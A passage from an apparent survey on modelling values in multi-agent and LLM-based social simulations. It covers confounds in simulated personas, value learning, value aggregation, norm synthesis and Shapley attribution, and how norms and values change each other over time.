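An instruction that changes an agent's values may also change what kind of person the model simulates. In *The Illusion of Intervention*, Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) gave simulated people only an age and a sex, then placed people with identical descriptions in different conditions. In one experiment, an AI assistant either praised or criticised a book. The researchers then asked the simulated people about traits that the conversation could not change, such as race or citizenship. Across several models and settings, the answers differed between conditions, so the experiments were partly comparing different people.

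Questions of this kind are called *negative controls*, and they would also be useful in research on values. Suppose agents told to value power cooperate less than agents told to value benevolence. If the agents told to value power also say they are much older, their imagined age might explain some of the difference.

In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) found a similar problem in simulated shopping experiments and recommended telling the model how the experiment works. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that this may alter the psychological process researchers want to simulate. Lin and colleagues instead specified more of each person's traits. Details closely related to the experiment usually reduced the unwanted differences, but general details such as income and education sometimes increased them. Since demographic details may also weaken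 assigned values, researchers who add them should measure faithfulness again.

*Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) compared matched runs that differed by one sentence in every agent's profile. In a simulated residential block, white households left at a rate 2.4 percentage points higher than Black households per half-year. The gap rose to 6.0 points when every family preferred not to live where most neighbours were "not your own kind".

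The researchers also checked what the agents did between the instruction and the outcome. They told households, in one sentence, that getting to know new neighbours improved their opinion of them. This hardly changed the gap, but the result is weak evidence about whether contact reduces segregation, because these households directed only 34% of their actions at neighbours, compared with 43% without the sentence. In a game designed to study how cooperation spreads, some effects appeared in the first round, before agents had seen what their partners did, so imitation couldn't have caused them.

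### Repeated runs, different models and independent judges

Repeating a simulation reduces the influence of chance but doesn't show whether the result depends on wording. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao et al., 2026) described the same strategic persona in different formats and ran a repeated prisoner's dilemma 30 times with each. Pairs of GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98% of the time with a plain version and 23% with a more descriptive one. Thirty runs with only one of these versions would have given a consistent but misleading result.

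Interaction can enlarge such differences. Changing the description shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against opponents with fixed strategies, and by 75 points when two GPT-5.2 agents played each other. For a DeepSeek model, interaction made the effect smaller. Changing the underlying model is therefore a separate check from changing the wording. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) cautions that a pattern found in only one model may be a by-product of how its developer trained it.

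Simulations without language models need independent checks too. An award-winning study by Bruch and Mare reported that segregation largely disappeared when people responded to small changes in a neighbourhood's composition. Van de Rijt and colleagues couldn't reproduce this result, so they had two programmers write the model separately in different programming languages. Both versions contradicted it, and Mare eventually acknowledged an error.

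A judge should not share the agents' biases. Zhang and colleagues warn that a language model may rate an absurdly aggressive reply as a good portrayal of an irritable person. In Atif and colleagues' study, Google made both the judge and two of the three models being assessed. Gemini and GPT-4o agents had similar strict scores, so there was no obvious favouritism, but judges from several developers and more human raters would make the result more convincing.

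Researchers can check a simulation against human data, but the check isn't independent if they tuned the model to the same data, as happened with the value agents in the ultimatum game. The comparison can also show whether a simulation is right about individuals but wrong about the population, or the reverse.

### What survives when agents express their values poorly

If two groups of agents differ only in their instructions, any reliable difference in outcome is an effect of those instructions, even if many agents never express the intended values. But that difference doesn't measure the effect the values would have if every agent held them.

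When agents don't affect one another, the measured effect may just be too small if some agents fail to express their assigned value. Suppose benevolent agents cooperate 80% of the time and others 40%. If only half the agents told to be benevolent become benevolent, their group will cooperate 60% of the time. The measured effect is then 20 percentage points instead of 40, but still in the right direction. For the same reason, finding no effect doesn't show that a value is unimportant unless the agents expressed it.

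Claims about tipping points are less secure. If half of a community is instructed to hold a value and only half of those agents follow the instruction, only 25% of the community holds the value. The tipping points in the CIVA communities are therefore shares of agents that were told to hold a value, and the shares that actually held it may differ. Claims about how a particular country or culture would behave are weaker still, because the simulated population may not have the mix of values that the researchers took from the survey.

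Discarding the unfaithful agents doesn't solve the problem. In Atif and colleagues' study, it would disproportionately remove agents with a persuasive style, so comparing the remaining groups could mix the effects of values with those of communication style. Researchers can avoid this by keeping every agent in the analysis, grouped by its instructions, and reporting separately how many expressed the intended values.

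## Choosing rules for agents that hold different values

In most of the models so far, the rules were fixed and the question was what agents with various values would do under them. A landlord drafting a booking sheet for the laundry room instead has to choose one set of rules for tenants who disagree about what matters. Researchers have developed methods for finding out what agents value, combining their value systems, searching for rules that serve the combined system, and checking what each rule contributes.

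### Learning values from comparisons

Asking people to score every option on every value takes a lot of effort, so researchers try to infer value systems from comparisons and choices. In the method that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues developed for individual agents, experts first say which of two options serves a given value better, such as which of two driving routes is more sustainable, and an algorithm learns a grounding that reproduces their answers. The algorithm then looks for weights that explain an agent's choices. It accepts any weights that rank the options as the agent does, even if they aren't the agent's own.

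Fixing the grounding first can cause trouble, as an example from *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* shows. An agent prefers option A to B, and B to C. On the first value, experts rank the options A, C, B, and on the second they rank them B, C, A. Both of these groundings fit the experts' rankings:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First grounding | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 0.3 and 0.3 |
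| Second grounding | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 0.3 and 0.7 |

With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the first grounding gives A, B and C totals of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, which match the agent's preferences. No weights work with the second grounding, because preferring A to B requires more weight on the first value and preferring B to C requires more on the second. The researchers therefore adjust the grounding and the weights together, giving priority to the grounding.

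For whole societies, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues learn one grounding that everyone shares, a small number of clusters of agents with similar weights, and one policy per cluster. Each policy specifies what to do in each situation and is meant to satisfy its cluster's weights as well as possible.

The agents compare pairs of action sequences, such as two ways of fighting a fire, and say which sequence serves each value better and which they prefer overall. The algorithm predicts their answers with the logit rule from the café example, setting β to 1. It then alternates between assigning each agent to the cluster whose weights best predict that agent's preferences and adjusting the grounding and the weights to fit the answers better. While it is learning the policies, it also asks agents to compare the behaviour those policies produce. Otherwise, it might learn to rank clumsy behaviour correctly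 without learning what the agents would do.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on two simulated societies. In the first, 15 firefighters with five value systems weighed professionalism against "proximity", meaning saving lives at all costs. For example, pausing to gather information about the fire scores 1 on professionalism and −0.5 on proximity. In the second, 28 drivers with 14 value systems weighed reaching their destination against pedestrians' safety and a comfortable ride.

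On comparisons held back from training, the clusters' weights correctly predicted 97% of the firefighters' preferences and 91% of the drivers'. An existing method that doesn't look for clusters reached 92% and 89%. The new method usually found four clusters of firefighters and sometimes the true five. It found four to six clusters of drivers, so a few value systems could represent 14 fairly well.

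The policies were less exact. Among the firefighters, only 47% of the clusters' policies were efficient, meaning that no other policy could serve one value better without serving the other worse. Most of the rest were nearly efficient. Sometimes two clusters with different weights ended up with the same policy.

The simulated agents all shared one grounding and combined their values with a weighted sum, as the method assumes. The tests therefore show that the algorithm can describe such a society, but not that real societies work this way. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues expect near-consensus on what values mean in some fields, such as medicine. Such agreement is less likely between two people who disagree about whether a polluting factory helps their community. A shared grounding would misrepresent at least one of them, and putting them in separate clusters wouldn't help, because clusters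 differ only in their weights.

### What a single cluster leaves out

An earlier version of the method, without policies, used real choices from a Swiss survey. In the survey, 388 train travellers each chose nine times between two connections that differed in travel time, price, number of changes and the interval between trains. The researchers assumed that comfort, saving time and saving money guided these choices.

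When the algorithm had to put everyone into one cluster, it gave comfort practically all the weight and predicted 80.7% of choices. With three clusters it predicted 84.5%:

| Cluster | Travellers | Largest weights | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | Comfort 0.92 | 86.5% |
| Time | 88 | Time 0.70, comfort 0.26 | 79.7% |
| Cost | 38 | Cost 0.89 | 81.6% |

The single cluster hides about a third of the travellers, so the smaller clusters matter more than the gain of four percentage points suggests. A railway that relied on the single cluster would see no reason to run faster or cheaper trains. The smaller clusters are also plausible because they fit the purposes of the trips, which the algorithm was not given. Business trips made up 23% of the time cluster but 9% of the whole sample, and shopping trips made up 16% of the cost cluster but 8% of the sample.

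The emphasis on comfort may be partly artificial, because in 28% of the comparisons neither connection was clearly more comfortable and the researchers let the model determine which one was. They also trained a model that treated all the travellers as one agent and ignored the three values. It predicted about 96% of choices, though its scores had little relation to time, cost or comfort. Differences between travellers therefore can't be the main reason that the clusters fail to predict some choices. A weighted sum of three values is probably too simple to describe how people choose trains.

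A travel app can give each cluster its own policy without resolving the disagreement between them, but a timetable or a tax applies to everybody, so its designer has to combine the value systems.

### Combining value systems

Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, look for the value system that is closest to everyone's. For a single weight, they choose the number s that makes this distance as small as possible:

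```
distance = ( w₁·|x₁ − s|^p + w₂·|x₂ − s|^p + … + wₙ·|xₙ − s|^p )^(1/p)
```

Each x is the weight one agent gives the value, and each w is that agent's influence on the result. The designer chooses p, which can be any whole number from 1 to infinity. A larger p makes a big disagreement count more compared with several small ones.

Suppose three agents with equal influence care only about fairness and equality. Two of them give fairness a weight of 0.9, and the third gives it 0.1. The table shows three possible results, with the smallest figure in each column in bold.

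| Combined weight on fairness | Sum of distances (p = 1) | Sum of squared distances (p = 2) | Largest distance (p = ∞) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | **0.80** | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 0.63 | 1.07 | **0.43** | 0.53 |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 0.48 | **0.40** |

At p = 1 the result is the median, so the majority gets exactly what it wants, whether the third agent's weight is 0.1 or 0.8. At p = 2 the result is the average, about 0.63. When p is infinite, only the largest disagreement counts, so the result is 0.5, halfway between the two extremes. Intermediate values of p give results between these, such as 0.57 at p = 3.

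Which result is right depends on whose disagreement matters, and that can't be settled mathematically. Lera-Leri and colleagues link p = 1 to the utilitarian aim of maximising total welfare, and infinite p to the philosopher John Rawls's concern for whoever is worst off. Both links hold only if distance from an agent's own weights measures how badly off that agent is. But rules based on the result might badly harm an agent whose weights are close to it and hardly affect one whose weights are far from it.

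### How much depends on p

The choice of p can reverse a ranking. Lera-Leri and colleagues combined survey data from 34 European countries on two values, religiosity and permissiveness. They measured each country's preference for religiosity by the share of people who called religion important in their lives. This measure is crude, since a person can be both religious and permissive, but they meant it only as an illustration. Religiosity ranks first when the combined figure is above 0.5.

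| | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = 3 | p = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every country counts equally | 0.504 | 0.535 | 0.548 | 0.580 |
| Countries count by population | 0.444 | 0.495 | 0.521 | 0.580 |

If countries are weighted by population, Europe prefers permissiveness at p = 2 but religiosity at p = 3, based on the same survey answers. When p is infinite, population has no effect. The result is then 0.58, halfway between Georgia at 0.94 and the Czech Republic at 0.22, and moderate changes in the other 32 countries would not affect it.

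A rule meant to protect minorities can therefore let the two most extreme members decide, and in a large group it may leave every option tied. Lera-Leri and colleagues also combined the value rankings of 795 residents of a Dutch municipality, estimated from a consultation on energy policy. Cost-effectiveness tied for first with protecting nature and the landscape at p = 1, and came first alone at p = 2. When p was infinite, all five values tied. In a big enough group, somebody will probably rank each value first and somebody else will rank it last, so every value ends up in the middle.

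Favouring the majority can also produce an empty result. The researchers separately combined the residents' views on which values were relevant to each of six policies. The most common link, between leadership and a policy of letting the municipality take charge, had 45% support. Since no link had a majority, the combined view at p = 1 was that no value was relevant to any policy, so a ranking of values could not be applied to the policies.

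Lera-Leri and colleagues advise decision-makers to plot how the result changes with p before choosing p. In the Dutch data, the result was equally far from the two extremes at a p of about 3, and in the European data at a p between 2 and 3. The same p can therefore give a result closer to the majority in one group and closer to the outliers in another. But plotting the results first also lets decision-makers pick the p that gives the answer they wanted.

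### The limits of any combination

Social choice theory, the study of how groups can combine their members' preferences, explains why no method avoids every problem. Suppose three tenants rank fairness, security and thrift:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant 1 | Fairness | Security | Thrift |
| Tenant 2 | Security | Thrift | Fairness |
| Tenant 3 | Thrift | Fairness | Security |

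Two of the three agents prefer fairness to security, two prefer security to thrift, and two prefer thrift to fairness. Majority voting on each pair therefore produces a cycle instead of a ranking.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty goes beyond majority voting. With three or more options, no method can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking and also meet three modest conditions. The first is that if everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too. The second is that the group's ranking of two options depends only on how members rank those two. The third is that no single member's preferences always decide the group's ranking.

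Lera-Leri and colleagues' method can use numerical weights as well as rankings, and the weights carry more information. Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out a sensible average of them. But averaging assumes that a weight of 0.9 means the same for every agent, which requires a shared grounding and, as in the driving example, agreement on units.

Agents may also misreport their values. If the agent who gives fairness a weight of 0.1 claims to give it 0, the average falls from 0.63 to 0.60 and the midpoint from 0.50 to 0.45, both closer to what that agent wants. The agent gains nothing by lying under the median, which is also the rule that ignores the minority in this example.

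### Searching for rules by simulation

Once designers know which values to serve, they need to find rules that serve them. In *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, Montes and Sierra (2022) test many sets of imposed norms in a simulation and judge each set by how well the final state serves the values, averaged over many runs. The earlier alignment formula averages over every step instead.

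Their example is a society of 200 agents whose initial wealth ranges from 0 to 100. In each round, the model sorts the agents by wealth into five groups of 40, and four norms apply:

- Each group pays a set share of its wealth into a common fund.
- The fund grows by 5%, and each group gets a set share of it to split equally among its members.
- Ten of the agents always try to evade the tax, and the authorities catch each of them with a set probability of at most 50%.
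- An evader who is caught pays the tax plus a fine, which is a set share of its wealth. It can't lose more than it has.

The researchers defined numerical measures for two values, equality and fairness. Equality is 1 minus twice the Gini index, so it equals 1 when everyone has the same wealth. Fairness means that evaders should end up poor, so its score rises from −1 when none of them are in the poorest group to 1 when all of them are. Before any rules apply, equality scores 0.34 and fairness −0.59.

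A genetic algorithm searched for the best set of rules. It started with 100 random sets and scored each one over 500 simulations of ten rounds. It then repeatedly drew two sets at random, kept the better one as a parent, and blended pairs of parents into new sets. It also copied the best five sets of each generation unchanged into the next.

Montes and Sierra ran the search with four goals. The first two were to maximize equality alone and fairness alone. The third was to maximize the product of the two scores, adjusted so that two negative scores don't make a positive one. The fourth was to maximize the lower of the two scores. The table lists tax rates and fund shares from the poorest group to the richest.

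| | Equality | Fairness | Product | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax rates (%) | 20, 29, 26, 35, 27 | 1, 30, 37, 72, 66 | 2, 79, 56, 65, 59 | 4, 60, 74, 33, 58 |
| Shares of the fund (%) | 20, 22, 19, 26, 13 | 2, 23, 42, 24, 9 | 2, 28, 25, 35, 10 | 3, 37, 35, 16, 9 |
| Chance of catching an evader | 44% | 45% | 31% | 45% |
| Fine | 61% | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Equality score | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
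| Fairness score | −0.28 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.74 |

The equality rules tax everyone at similar rates and share out the fund almost evenly. They leave the society nearly equal, but many evaders end up among its richest members.

The fairness rules rely little on fines. They take a lot from the two richest groups, where undetected evaders accumulate, and give the largest share of the fund to the middle group, where most members are honest. Evaders who fall into the poorest group stay there, because it receives only 2% of the fund. But the poorest group has 40 places and there are only ten evaders, so at least 30 of its members are always honest, and the fairness score doesn't measure the harm to them.

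We can apply these results to the three agents who disagreed about fairness and equality. If the designer scores the four sets of rules with a combined weight of 0.9 on fairness, the fairness rules score highest. With a weight of 0.63 or 0.5, the product rules score highest, though only by about 0.01 at 0.63. The agent who gives fairness a weight of 0.1 would choose the equality rules. The choice of p can therefore determine how much tax people pay.

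### Testing whether values are compatible

How compatible values are depends on the rules as well as on the values themselves. Montes and Sierra define the compatibility of several values under a set of rules as the lowest score any of those values gets. For equality and fairness, it is −0.28 under rules chosen to promote equality and 0.60 under rules chosen to promote fairness. The first figure is low because the equality rules serve fairness poorly, whereas the fairness rules also promote equality.

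Searching for rules that maximize the lower of the two scores raised compatibility from 0.71, under the product rules, to 0.74. Equality rose by 0.03, while fairness fell by 0.14. Montes and Sierra concede that this could be seen as not much of an improvement. The trade-off resembles the one between values of p, except that the designer protects the worst-served value instead of the agent who disagrees most.

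### What each rule contributes

A designer may also want to know which norms produce the outcome. Removing them one at a time can mislead, because norms often depend on one another. For example, a fine has no effect if nobody catches evaders.

Montes and Sierra use the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing credit among members of a team. They take every order in which the norms could be introduced, measure how much each norm changes the score when it is added, and average those changes. Suppose catching evaders alone raises fairness by 0.2, fines alone do nothing, and the two together raise it by 0.8. Catching adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.8 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.5. Fines add 0 if they come first and 0.6 if they come second, so their value is 0.3, and the two values add up to the total gain of 0.8.

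In the tax example, "removing" a norm means resetting it to a baseline with no tax, no detection, no fines and an equal division of the fund. The table shows how much each norm contributes to the goal the rules were designed for.

| | Equality rules | Fairness rules | Product rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax rates | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Division of the fund | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Catching evaders | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
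| Fines | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Total gain over the baseline | 0.61 | 1.52 | 0.88 |

(The last column's four values add up to only 0.83, so at least one of them is probably wrong.)

Montes and Sierra conclude from the first column that collecting taxes shrinks the gaps in wealth and that redistribution hardly matters, but the baseline may explain this result differently. Suppose two agents have 20 and 80, and each pays a quarter in tax. They are left with 15 and 60, so one is still four times as rich as the other. The relative gap narrows only when they split the fund equally, which gives them about 28 and 73. Redistribution gets almost no credit because the baseline already divides the fund equally, so reverting that norm to its baseline changes very little. A Shapley value measures what a norm adds to a particular baseline, and a different baseline could divide the credit differently.

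Taxes may affect the score even though their Shapley value in the last column is zero. Montes and Sierra prove that a norm with a Shapley value of zero has no effect if adding a norm never lowers the score, but the product rules don't meet that condition. Taxes may raise the score in some combinations of norms and lower it in others, and the changes may cancel out.

### Scoring norms directly

Serramià and colleagues use a *norm promotion function*, which specifies how strongly each norm supports each value, to choose norms without simulating their effects. A designer might specify, for example, that fining tax evaders strongly promotes fairness and does nothing for equality. An algorithm then picks the set of norms that best serves the given values without including norms that conflict with one another.

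This approach is quick, but the result depends on whether those statements are true. Montes and Sierra object that the promotion function comes without further justification. In their own example, the set of rules with the heaviest fines scores lower on fairness than the fairness rules and the product rules. A designer scoring norms by intuition could easily have ranked it first, because it also has the joint-highest chance of catching evaders.

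Direct scores have an advantage when people care about the rule itself. A camera in the laundry room might shorten the queue, but tenants may object to being filmed. A promotion function can reflect that objection by giving the camera a low score on privacy. A designer could use direct scores to exclude unacceptable norms and then simulate the rest.

### When agents respond to the rules

Simulation has its own weakness if the agents don't react to the rules. In the tax example, ten agents always try to evade and the other 190 always pay, whatever the rates. Economists call a general form of this objection the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued that patterns of behaviour observed under one policy may not hold under another.

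The published settings are enough to calculate whether honest agents would gain by evading tax. An evader pays nothing if it escapes, and the tax plus a fine if it is caught. Under the product rules, the second-poorest group pays 79% of its wealth in tax. An evader in that group would have a 31% chance of being caught and losing everything, so on average it would lose 31% of its wealth. The table gives the same calculation for every group over a single round.

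| Rules | Average loss from evading | Groups that would lose less by evading |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | 36–42% | None |
| Fairness | 26–45% | The two richest |
| Product | 24–31% | All except the poorest |
| Lower score | 40–45% | The second-poorest, the middle and the richest |

Under the product rules, 160 of the 200 agents are in groups that would save money by evading. If most of them evaded, the fund would shrink. Fairness would also collapse, because the poorest group has room for only 40 agents. The simulation's high scores depend on honest agents continuing to pay when it isn't in their interest. Some people would do so because they value honesty or fear disgrace, but the model doesn't include those motives.

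Montes and Sierra left out the agents' reasoning to keep the example simple, and they expect the best rules to depend on how agents reason. Their method can use agents that learn or plan, but the search would have to let the agents adapt to each candidate set of rules before scoring it, which would take much longer. The same rules might also lead to different outcomes, as they did at the crossroads, where chance decided which road got priority. The designer would then have to choose between rules that do well on average and rules that never do very badly.

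A simpler safeguard is to have the search reject any rules under which evading tax costs less than paying it. In this model, that would rule out every tax rate above 50%, since the authorities catch at most half of the evaders and nobody can lose more than they have. Of the four sets of rules, only the equality rules would pass, and they have the lowest fairness score.

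## How norms and outcomes change values in return

People may come to care about different things after years of being rewarded or punished under a rule, or after living through a collective outcome such as a shortage or an epidemic. However, a designer searching for the best rules for a group usually treats its members' values as given.

### A change in behaviour or a change in values

A new rule can change what agents do without changing what they value. Ana, the café owner who cares mainly about wealth, preferred keeping 80% of the profit (option X) to sharing it with her staff (option Y). The table shows three changes that would each make her choose Y instead.

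| What changes | How it changes | Score of X | Score of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | **0.62** | 0.55 |
| Behaviour only | A tax takes a quarter of what she keeps under X, so X's wealth score falls from 0.8 to 0.6 | 0.48 | **0.55** |
| Ranking of her values | Her weight on wealth falls from 0.7 to 0.4, so fairness now comes first | 0.44 | **0.70** |
| Meaning of a value | She decides that a fair split must include all the staff, so X now scores 0 on fairness and Y scores 1 | 0.56 | **0.58** |

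An observer would see Ana make the same choice in the last three rows. Repealing the tax would help tell these cases apart, because she would go back to X if only the tax had moved her, but stay with Y if her weights or her idea of fairness had changed. Measuring behaviour while a norm is in force therefore can't show that the norm has changed anyone's values.

*Modelling Values in Social, Technical, and Ecological Systems* (Melnyk, Edmonds and colleagues, 2024) cites the philosopher Ibo van de Poel, who describes three ways values can change besides gaining a new ranking or a new meaning. A value may be entirely new, an old value may become relevant to a design it did not affect before, or designers may translate a value into different requirements. For example, privacy becomes relevant to a laundry room when the landlord considers installing a camera.

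Changes in behaviour may also change values. In the classroom study described earlier, pupils' behaviour predicted their later values, as one would expect if people gradually come to value what they regularly do.

### Value-norm equilibrium

In *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026) use the term *value-norm equilibrium* for a state in which a system's norms and its members' values support each other. In this state, members can serve their values and comply with the norms through the same actions. The paper mainly concerns systems in which software agents act for people or organisations, who remain accountable for what the agents do.

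Not every alignment equilibrium qualifies. When Mia and Tom both always defect, neither can do better by changing strategy alone. But a norm of mutual defection would serve only Tom's value, which is equality, and not Mia's, which is personal gain.

Ajmeri and colleagues distinguish six kinds of mismatch:

| What conflicts | Their example |
|---|---|
| A member's action and own values | Someone gets vaccinated despite religious principles against it |
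| A member's action and a norm | Someone doesn't wear a mask during a pandemic |
| A member's values and a norm | Vaccination is mandatory for someone whose values oppose it |
| A member's values and the society's values | A lung patient works with people who don't wear masks |
| A norm and the society's values | A vaccination requirement outlasts the pandemic |
| A norm and the society's behaviour | Most passengers ignore a strict mask rule |

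High compliance can hide some of these conflicts, because the person who gets vaccinated against their principles is counted as a success. Ajmeri and colleagues point out that existing measures don't distinguish people who have internalized a norm from people who comply only because they fear punishment. They suggest also tracking objections, trust and emotional reactions, and looking for repeated violations, since a single violation may mean nothing.

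When norms and values conflict, the organisation or its members can adjust. In *norm revision*, the organisation adds, drops or modifies norms. In *value reflection*, a member re-ranks its values, changes how strongly it holds them, or recognises one it had not been aware of. For example, a tenant may discover how much she cares about privacy only when a security camera goes up in her building. If the organisation does all the adjusting, it may keep changing its norms to meet passing demands. If members never reconsider their values, the organisation may need increasingly rigid or complicated norms to manage the remaining conflicts.

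Ajmeri and colleagues also propose two tipping points. At one, a shift in values triggers a revision of the norms, for example because people no longer trust an organisation to keep them safe and stop following its rules. At the other, a norm produces a lasting change in values, for example because members quickly adopt and internalise it.

Ajmeri and colleagues offer a research agenda without experiments, and they say that nobody has yet formalised these thresholds. Equilibrium also does not guarantee a good society, since a community that despises outsiders and has a norm of shunning them would be in equilibrium too. The researchers accept that near-equilibrium may be enough and that some disobedience can be desirable.

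### How fast each side moves

Norms and values that change too slowly can fall behind events, and Ajmeri and colleagues warn that changing too quickly can leave people unable to coordinate. A small model illustrates how the two speeds interact, using numbers that don't come from data.

Let n be how strictly a laundry-room norm requires tenants to take turns, from 0 to 1, and let v be how strict the tenants' values would have it be, on average. At each step the norm moves a fraction a of the way towards the values, and the values move a fraction b of the way towards the norm:

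```
new n = n + a × (v − n)
new v = v + b × (n − v)
```

Suppose the norm starts at 0.2 and the values at 0.8, with a = 0.3 and b = 0.1.

| Step | Norm | Values | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.13 |
| Eventually | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0 |

Each step multiplies the gap by 1 − a − b, which is 0.6 here. The two sides meet at

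```
(b × starting n + a × starting v) / (a + b)  =  (0.02 + 0.24) / 0.4  =  0.65
```

The norm moves three times as fast as the values, so it covers three times the distance, and the two meet closer to where the values started. If the landlord never revised the norm (a = 0), the tenants' values would eventually fall to 0.2.

When a + b is greater than 1, the gap changes sign at each step. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.6, the norm rises to 0.74 and the values fall to 0.44, so a norm that was too lax is now too strict. The gap goes from 0.6 to −0.3 to 0.15, and keeps shrinking. When a + b is greater than 2, the gap still changes sign but grows. With a = 1.2 and b = 1, it goes from 0.6 to −0.72 to 0.86. This happens only if at least one side moves by more than the whole gap, as a landlord might by overreacting to complaints.

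The swings arise because each side responds to the other's previous position. If the landlord revised the norm first and the tenants then responded to the new version, each round would multiply the gap by (1 − a)(1 − b), and the gap could change sign only if one of the rates was above 1.

The model has no tipping points, because it treats small and large gaps the same way. It also averages what tenants want, so if half wanted no rule and half wanted the strictest possible one, a norm of 0.5 would show no gap even though no tenant wanted it.

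Outside events are missing too. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, include them in a similar model of a person and a personal AI assistant. The assistant updates its picture of the person's values, while its influence pulls those values back towards that picture, and so towards the person's past. Meanwhile, the person learns from a social environment that keeps changing. If the environment changes steadily, the person's values trail behind it by this many steps:

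```
lag = (influence + updating) / (updating × learning)
```

With the researchers' standard rates of 0.1 for influence, 0.1 for updating and 0.05 for learning, the lag is 40 steps. It would be 20 without influence from the assistant and 120 with an influence of 0.5. However strong the influence, the assistant's picture is never more than 10 steps behind the person in this steady state, so the two can seem well matched while both are badly out of date.

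Tomašev and colleagues also simulated a sudden change in the environment. People under weak influence recovered quickly, while people under strong influence were still badly adapted when the simulation ended. The researchers describe the second group as trapped, but their equations for a single person imply that this group would also recover if the environment stayed the same afterward, though almost three times as slowly.

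In this model, less influence from the assistant is always better, largely because the environment defines which values are best and the assistant can only pull people towards their past. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting social change can be morally necessary.

### Simulated countries in a pandemic

If values and rules change together, it is hard to tell whether one drives the other. Ale Ebrahim Dehkordi, Melnyk and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the Interplay Between National Strategies and Value Change*, tried to find out by programming the two changes separately. They simulated 100 unnamed countries in a pandemic, with each step lasting two weeks. A country became dissatisfied when infections, unemployment or lost freedom passed the level it could tolerate. It then updated its public health measures and, if enough time had passed, its values.

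A country could choose new measures by consulting a decision tree trained on real governments' decisions or by copying another country. Depending on the scenario, it could also change a measure at random or respond to its number of infections. Each country had two values, openness to change and conservation, which always added up to 1. When dissatisfied, countries with an openness of 0.5 or more became less open, and the rest became more open. The most open countries could change their values at every step, but the most conservative ones only at every eighth step.

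Over 10,800 runs, measures were generally milder when total openness was higher. The correlation between openness and strictness was −0.99 in scenarios with random changes and −0.72 in those where countries responded to infections. The program had no rule making open countries choose mild measures, and Ale Ebrahim Dehkordi and colleagues conclude that openness did not directly cause them. On their account, open countries adapted more often and so had less dissatisfaction, while conservative countries faced sudden dissatisfaction and needed stricter measures.

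However, the two processes were partly linked. When a country's values changed, so did its tolerance for unemployment and lost freedom, which affected when it next revised its measures. Countries also copied others that had started with similar values.

The correlation may also have a simpler cause. Every country began with no measures, so strictness could only rise at first. Total openness probably fell, because open countries shifted toward conservatism sooner and further than conservative countries shifted toward openness. Two such trends would be strongly correlated even if neither affected the other. Comparing more and less open countries at the same point in the pandemic would be a better test. The researchers call their treatment of value change very simplistic and draw no conclusions about how to manage a pandemic.

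### New values in response to moral problems

The simulated countries could only shift weight between two existing values. In *Modelling Value Change* (de Wildt and van de Poel, 2024), a society can also gain and lose values. The model draws on the philosopher John Dewey and treats values as tools for recognising and solving moral problems.

In this model, a society uses technologies to meet its needs, and the technologies cause moral problems. For example, a society that values safety and reliability chooses coal over nuclear power. Coal damages the environment, but nobody sees this as a moral problem until the damage becomes severe. Sustainability then becomes a value, which makes coal less acceptable and may lead to the invention of wind power. Wind turbines spoil views and make noise, so the process can start again.

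Once a society recognises a problem, it can respond by raising the importance of the relevant value temporarily, by raising it permanently, or by looking for a better technology. De Wildt and van de Poel ran the model 7,168 times with different settings. They had four main findings:

- Societies that quickly forgot unused values had more severe problems, because they mostly noticed them late.
- The worst results came from combining large, sudden changes in needs with little openness to change. Open societies had fewer recognised problems, but more unrecognised ones and more new ones, probably because new technologies brought new side effects.
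- Sudden, large changes in values, which the researchers call moral revolutions, usually happened when problems were numerous and values were few, often only two.
- Societies sometimes went on using a technology they considered unacceptable. The researchers had expected this when values changed and innovation was low, but it also happened in societies that innovated a lot. Where societies rarely innovated and mostly changed their values temporarily, it happened often but briefly. A temporary change in values got the society out of the situation, but the same situation came back once the old values returned.

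The first finding is close to an assumption, since values in the model are designed to detect problems early. The result about open societies is more informative because it shows that the same flexibility can both solve and create problems. De Wildt and van de Poel did not compare their results with real societies, and they acknowledge that it is often hard to tell whether a result comes from Dewey's idea or from other modelling choices. Everyone in a simulated society also shares the same values, so the model can't show how a dissenting minority might start a moral revolution.

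### Rules that agents make for themselves

Agents may write new rules themselves when their values or circumstances change. Researchers call a lasting system of rules and the means of enforcing it an *institution*. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) observes that most agent-based models of economies treat institutions as fixed. It cites as one exception a 2021 model by Roos and colleagues, in which employees acting on their values change a company's norms of cooperation and shirking.

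Unfair rules can also prompt change. Afshar Sedigh, Purvis and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of meta-roles on the evolution of organisational institutions*, simulated two historical trading societies, the Armenian merchants of New Julfa and the English East India Company. In the simulations, unfair institutions caused internal conflict in agents, and changes in agents' roles, combined with certain features of the institution, led to new rules.

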